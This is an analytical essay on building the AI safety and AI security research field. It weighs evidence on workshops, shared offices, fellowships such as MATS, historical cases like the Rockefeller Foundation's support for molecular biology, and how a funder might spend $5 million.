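Workshops are a cheap way to introduce people from two disciplines. The best evidence on what a short meeting can do comes from a Harvard experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, which was part of a grant programme that offered $800,000 for new uses of medical imaging. To be eligible, a team needed at least one member who had attended one of three evening events.

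Each of the 402 participants spent the 90-minute session in a randomly chosen room of roughly 30 to 40 people, discussing posters of each other's ideas. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information.

Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 applied for a grant together (0.28%). Of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same night in different rooms, 33 applied together (0.16%). At that lower rate, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together, so sharing a room produced around eight extra joint applications. Participants spent 603 hours in the rooms, or about 75 hours per extra application.

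The published 75% increase has a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112%, which looks too narrow. The simplest model's estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error implies a range that includes zero.

The benefit also went to people who already worked on the same subject. Based on the published tables, the share of pairs in the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology, who applied together rose from about 0.4% to 1.3% when they had shared a room. For pairs from different areas, it was 0.14% whether or not they had shared a room. Pairs of an imaging specialist and a clinician seem to have gained about as much as other pairs, though only nine such pairs from the same room applied together. An organiser who wants to connect security with machine learning should therefore probably choose one problem, such as prompt injection, and invite people from both fields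 who already work on it.

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Engineering serendipity*, ran a similar experiment with 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical symposium. They used electronic badges to record who interacted, then followed the scientists' publications. In a summary for managers, the team reports that some common interests helped people learn from each other and collaborate, but that people in the same field could see each other as competitors.

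New conferences such as SaTML give researchers a place to meet regularly and publish, but they take years of unpaid work and may not replace the older venues.

Shared offices give people much more time together than a workshop does. Catalini studied laboratory moves forced by asbestos removal in Paris, which are a good test of this effect because researchers had little choice about their neighbours. The moves came in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice. Catalini used publications up to 2010 to compare each pair of laboratories before and after a move.

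During the removal, 383 pairs of laboratories came to share a building, which made a pair about 3.5 times as likely to publish together. Collaboration was still rare. In a typical year, 0.4% of all pairs on campus published together. At that rate, one or two of the 383 pairs would have published together each year before the moves, and about five afterwards.

Most of the increase came from laboratories that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, including those with less similar research. This differs from the Harvard result, perhaps because 90 minutes is enough for two cancer specialists but not for people who lack a common vocabulary. Moving 248 pairs apart did not significantly affect whether they collaborated, so a temporary stay may be enough to start a lasting partnership.

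Working with new neighbours also took time away from other partners. During the moves, the share of laboratories' work done with neighbours rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share done with laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. A funder who counts only the new collaborations inside a shared office would miss this loss.

Constellation offers workspace in Berkeley, for a fee, to visitors from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments (*Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*). An office like this can connect disciplines if it admits people from outside AI safety. If nearly everyone there already works in the field, it mainly strengthens an existing cluster.

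Grants can require partners from two disciplines, but the partners may already know each other, or may divide the money and work separately. The Harvard programme required at least two investigators per application, yet 66% of applications included only one person from the symposium, with any partners coming from elsewhere. A funder who wants new collaborations could exclude pairs who have published together, and hold back half the money until the partners produce something that requires both sets of skills, such as a defence that security engineers have tried to break.

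### Creating permanent jobs

Academic posts can outlast a funder's interest, and a professor can train students for decades. But funding these posts is slow and expensive. At a hypothetical $400,000 a year, a professor with a small laboratory would cost $2 million over five years. The investment can fail if the professor leaves for an AI company, or if the department rewards only papers in its own discipline.

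Paying for a doctoral student costs less than creating a permanent post and still adds a trained person to the field. For example, the company Mace AI is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026).

Universities may pay for more posts themselves if students want the courses. *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (Geller, 2026) reports surging student interest in AI safety. A funder could pay for a post's first few years if the university agrees to keep it afterwards.

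### What happened to the fellows

Fellowship organisers report that most of their fellows go on to work in AI safety or publish their research. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* counts 446 fellows over four years and says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* says the same of more than 80% of its first cohort. Anthropic reports having had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from their fellowship.

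According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2024 survey of MATS alumni got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of respondents worked on alignment. These results may exclude people who lost touch. The share among all alumni surveyed could range from 36%, if no nonrespondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. The survey also found that 63% of respondents had met research collaborators through MATS, which suggests that a fellowship can connect researchers as well as bring people into the field.

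A 2025 MATS survey got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. The survey's job figures are hard to use because one table lists 94% of the latest cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, while the accompanying text gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more.

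A high placement rate does not show that the fellowship caused the placements. Selective programmes choose talented people who already want to enter the field, and many would have found another way in. The Paris study illustrates this selection bias. Before the asbestos removal, neighbouring laboratories were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as others, partly because laboratories that wanted to work together had chosen to be close. During the moves, when laboratories had less choice about location, the gap in this simple comparison shrank to 14%.

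Suppose a fellowship admits 120 people and 96 of them (80%) later work in AI safety. If 72 of those 96 would have done so anyway, the programme added only 24. If stipends and computing cost $39,000 per fellow, the total is $4.68 million, which is $48,750 for each person who went on to work in AI safety but $195,000 for each person the programme added.

The best public comparison would be between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS mentors rank their applicants, so MATS could follow the last few people each mentor accepted and the first few on the waiting list. It would also need to record any other fellowships these people took. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 people from nine programmes, found that over 10% took another fellowship afterwards, so two programmes may each count the same person as a success.

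Even this comparison could overstate the benefit to the field. In the 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with providing professional connections. Better skills let people do more, but a better CV may only help a fellow get a job that another candidate would otherwise have taken, which adds no one to the field.

### Planned fields in the past

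Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 case studies of early field growth include bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. The founders of successful fields mostly did unsurprising things, such as holding conferences, starting journals and paying for research. Cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (the proposal to build machines that assemble products atom by atom) both stayed small. Poor relations with scientists in neighbouring fields seem to have contributed in both cases.

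The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology is a famous success. In 1932 the mathematician Warren Weaver took charge of the Foundation's natural sciences programme and began to fund physicists and chemists to work on biological problems. The historian Lily Kay estimates that the programme spent about $25 million in the US by 1959. Some of the money paid for instruments that few biology departments could afford. A Rockefeller fellowship brought the physicist Max Delbrück to California in 1937, where he began the research on viruses that led to the phage group.

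It is harder to say how much of molecular biology would have developed without the Foundation. Weaver was good at finding promising people, so their later success is partly evidence of his judgement. Another historian, Pnina Abir-Am, argues that the Foundation's admirers give it too much credit. Still, Weaver supported people for many years and gave them tools from another discipline, which is more than most short fellowships can do.

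Field-building had more disappointing results in American geriatrics, the medical care of old people. From the 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation paid for geriatric training centres and academic careers. Academic geriatrics grew, but the number of certified geriatricians fell from about 10,300 in 2000 to 7,400 in 2022, according to the geriatrician Jerry Gurwitz. Many training places stayed empty, partly because doctors who trained for an extra year could end up earning less than they would have in general medicine. More training places could not raise their pay. AI security could have the same problem wherever nonprofits and governments pay much less than banks.

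### Objections to rapid growth

Fast growth can lower quality if experienced researchers have less time for each newcomer. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and the autumn one lasts ten weeks. Fellows with so little time have a good reason to choose a project that is likely to succeed over a more ambitious one. MATS has around 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so fellows should get individual attention during the programme, but it is unclear who will check their work afterwards. Publication rates don't show whether quality has held up, because a finished paper may be wrong or unimportant.

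Field-building can also spread a narrow agenda, especially when a few donors pay for most of it. Anthropic says its fellows investigate some of the company's highest-priority safety questions. A company can reasonably fund its own priorities, and newcomers usually need direction. Anthropic has also added mentors in areas such as security and model welfare. The MATS Residency goes further by paying researchers to pursue their own agendas, but it takes at most 30 people a year. Repeating Garg's count of fellowship projects each year could show whether the range of subjects was widening.

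The most serious objection is that safety programmes may train people who then make AI more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni from the early cohorts who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, although one also worked on alignment. The third supported safety start-ups. Three is a small number, but the count depends on how alumni describe their own jobs, and many did not answer the survey.

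AI companies might well have hired someone else for the pretraining jobs that alumni took, but the same is true of many safety jobs. Organisers who assume that alumni are replaceable in pretraining jobs should assume the same when they count safety placements. A programme can reduce the risk of contributing to more capable models by choosing mentors whose projects don't also improve models in general. Securing a data centre, for example, teaches little about how to train a stronger model.

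### How to spend $5 million

Suppose a funder has $5 million and wants more people who can do both security and machine learning. It could fund fellowships for beginners or six-month placements for senior security engineers. The costs and success rates in this example are invented.

| | Beginner's fellowship | Senior placement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Share working in AI security two years later | 80% | 60% |
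| Share who would have done so anyway | 60% | 10% |
| Cost per person in the field | $75,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost per person added | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The fellowship and the senior-engineer option cost the same per person added, once the funder subtracts the people who would have entered the field anyway. Without that subtraction, the fellowship looks less than a third as expensive. The senior engineers are the better choice because they can do difficult work and supervise others sooner.

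The number of available mentors limits how many placements are worth funding. The whole $5 million would pay for 33 placements, but if a survey found that only 12 teams could each host one engineer, the other 21 engineers would have nobody to show them how AI systems differ from the ones they know.

Funders could add hosts by paying part-time specialists to work full time. The AI infrastructure security specialists in Chaver's estimate spend, on average, only a third to half of their time on the field. If four of them could go from 40% of their time to full time, the field would gain 2.4 full-time equivalents, which would cost $600,000 for a year at $250,000 each. If those four hosted six engineers between them, the funder could pay for 18 placements.

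| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 18 senior placements | $2.7 million |
| More time from four part-time experts | $0.6 million |
| Eight grants for new pairs of security and machine-learning researchers | $0.8 million |
| Two workshops, each on one problem | $0.1 million |
| First-year salaries for two people after their placements | $0.5 million |
| Follow-up of participants and a comparison group | $0.3 million |

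At the rates in the first table, the placements would add nine people. The simple cost calculation gives 17 for $5 million, but it assumes unlimited hosts.

The $0.9 million for grants and workshops makes sense only if the two groups seldom collaborate. An analyst could check this by comparing their coauthorship network with a null model and with similar pairs of fields. If links are already common, the money would do more good as salaries. If most links run through one or two authors, the funder should choose pairs of researchers that don't include them, so that the groups are also connected through other people.

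If the host teams have room but few good engineers apply, the funder should raise the pay or offer remote placements before paying for more mentor time. If engineers do well but return to banks because nobody has a job for them, the funder should support permanent posts before a second round of placements.

The funder could also test whether the placements work. If 36 finalists seem about equally good, it could choose 18 by lottery and follow all 36 for two years. If 11 people from the placement group and two from the other group were then in the field, that would be strong evidence of a benefit. A difference of 11 to seven could easily be chance, so funders with similar programmes would need to combine their data to detect a smaller effect.
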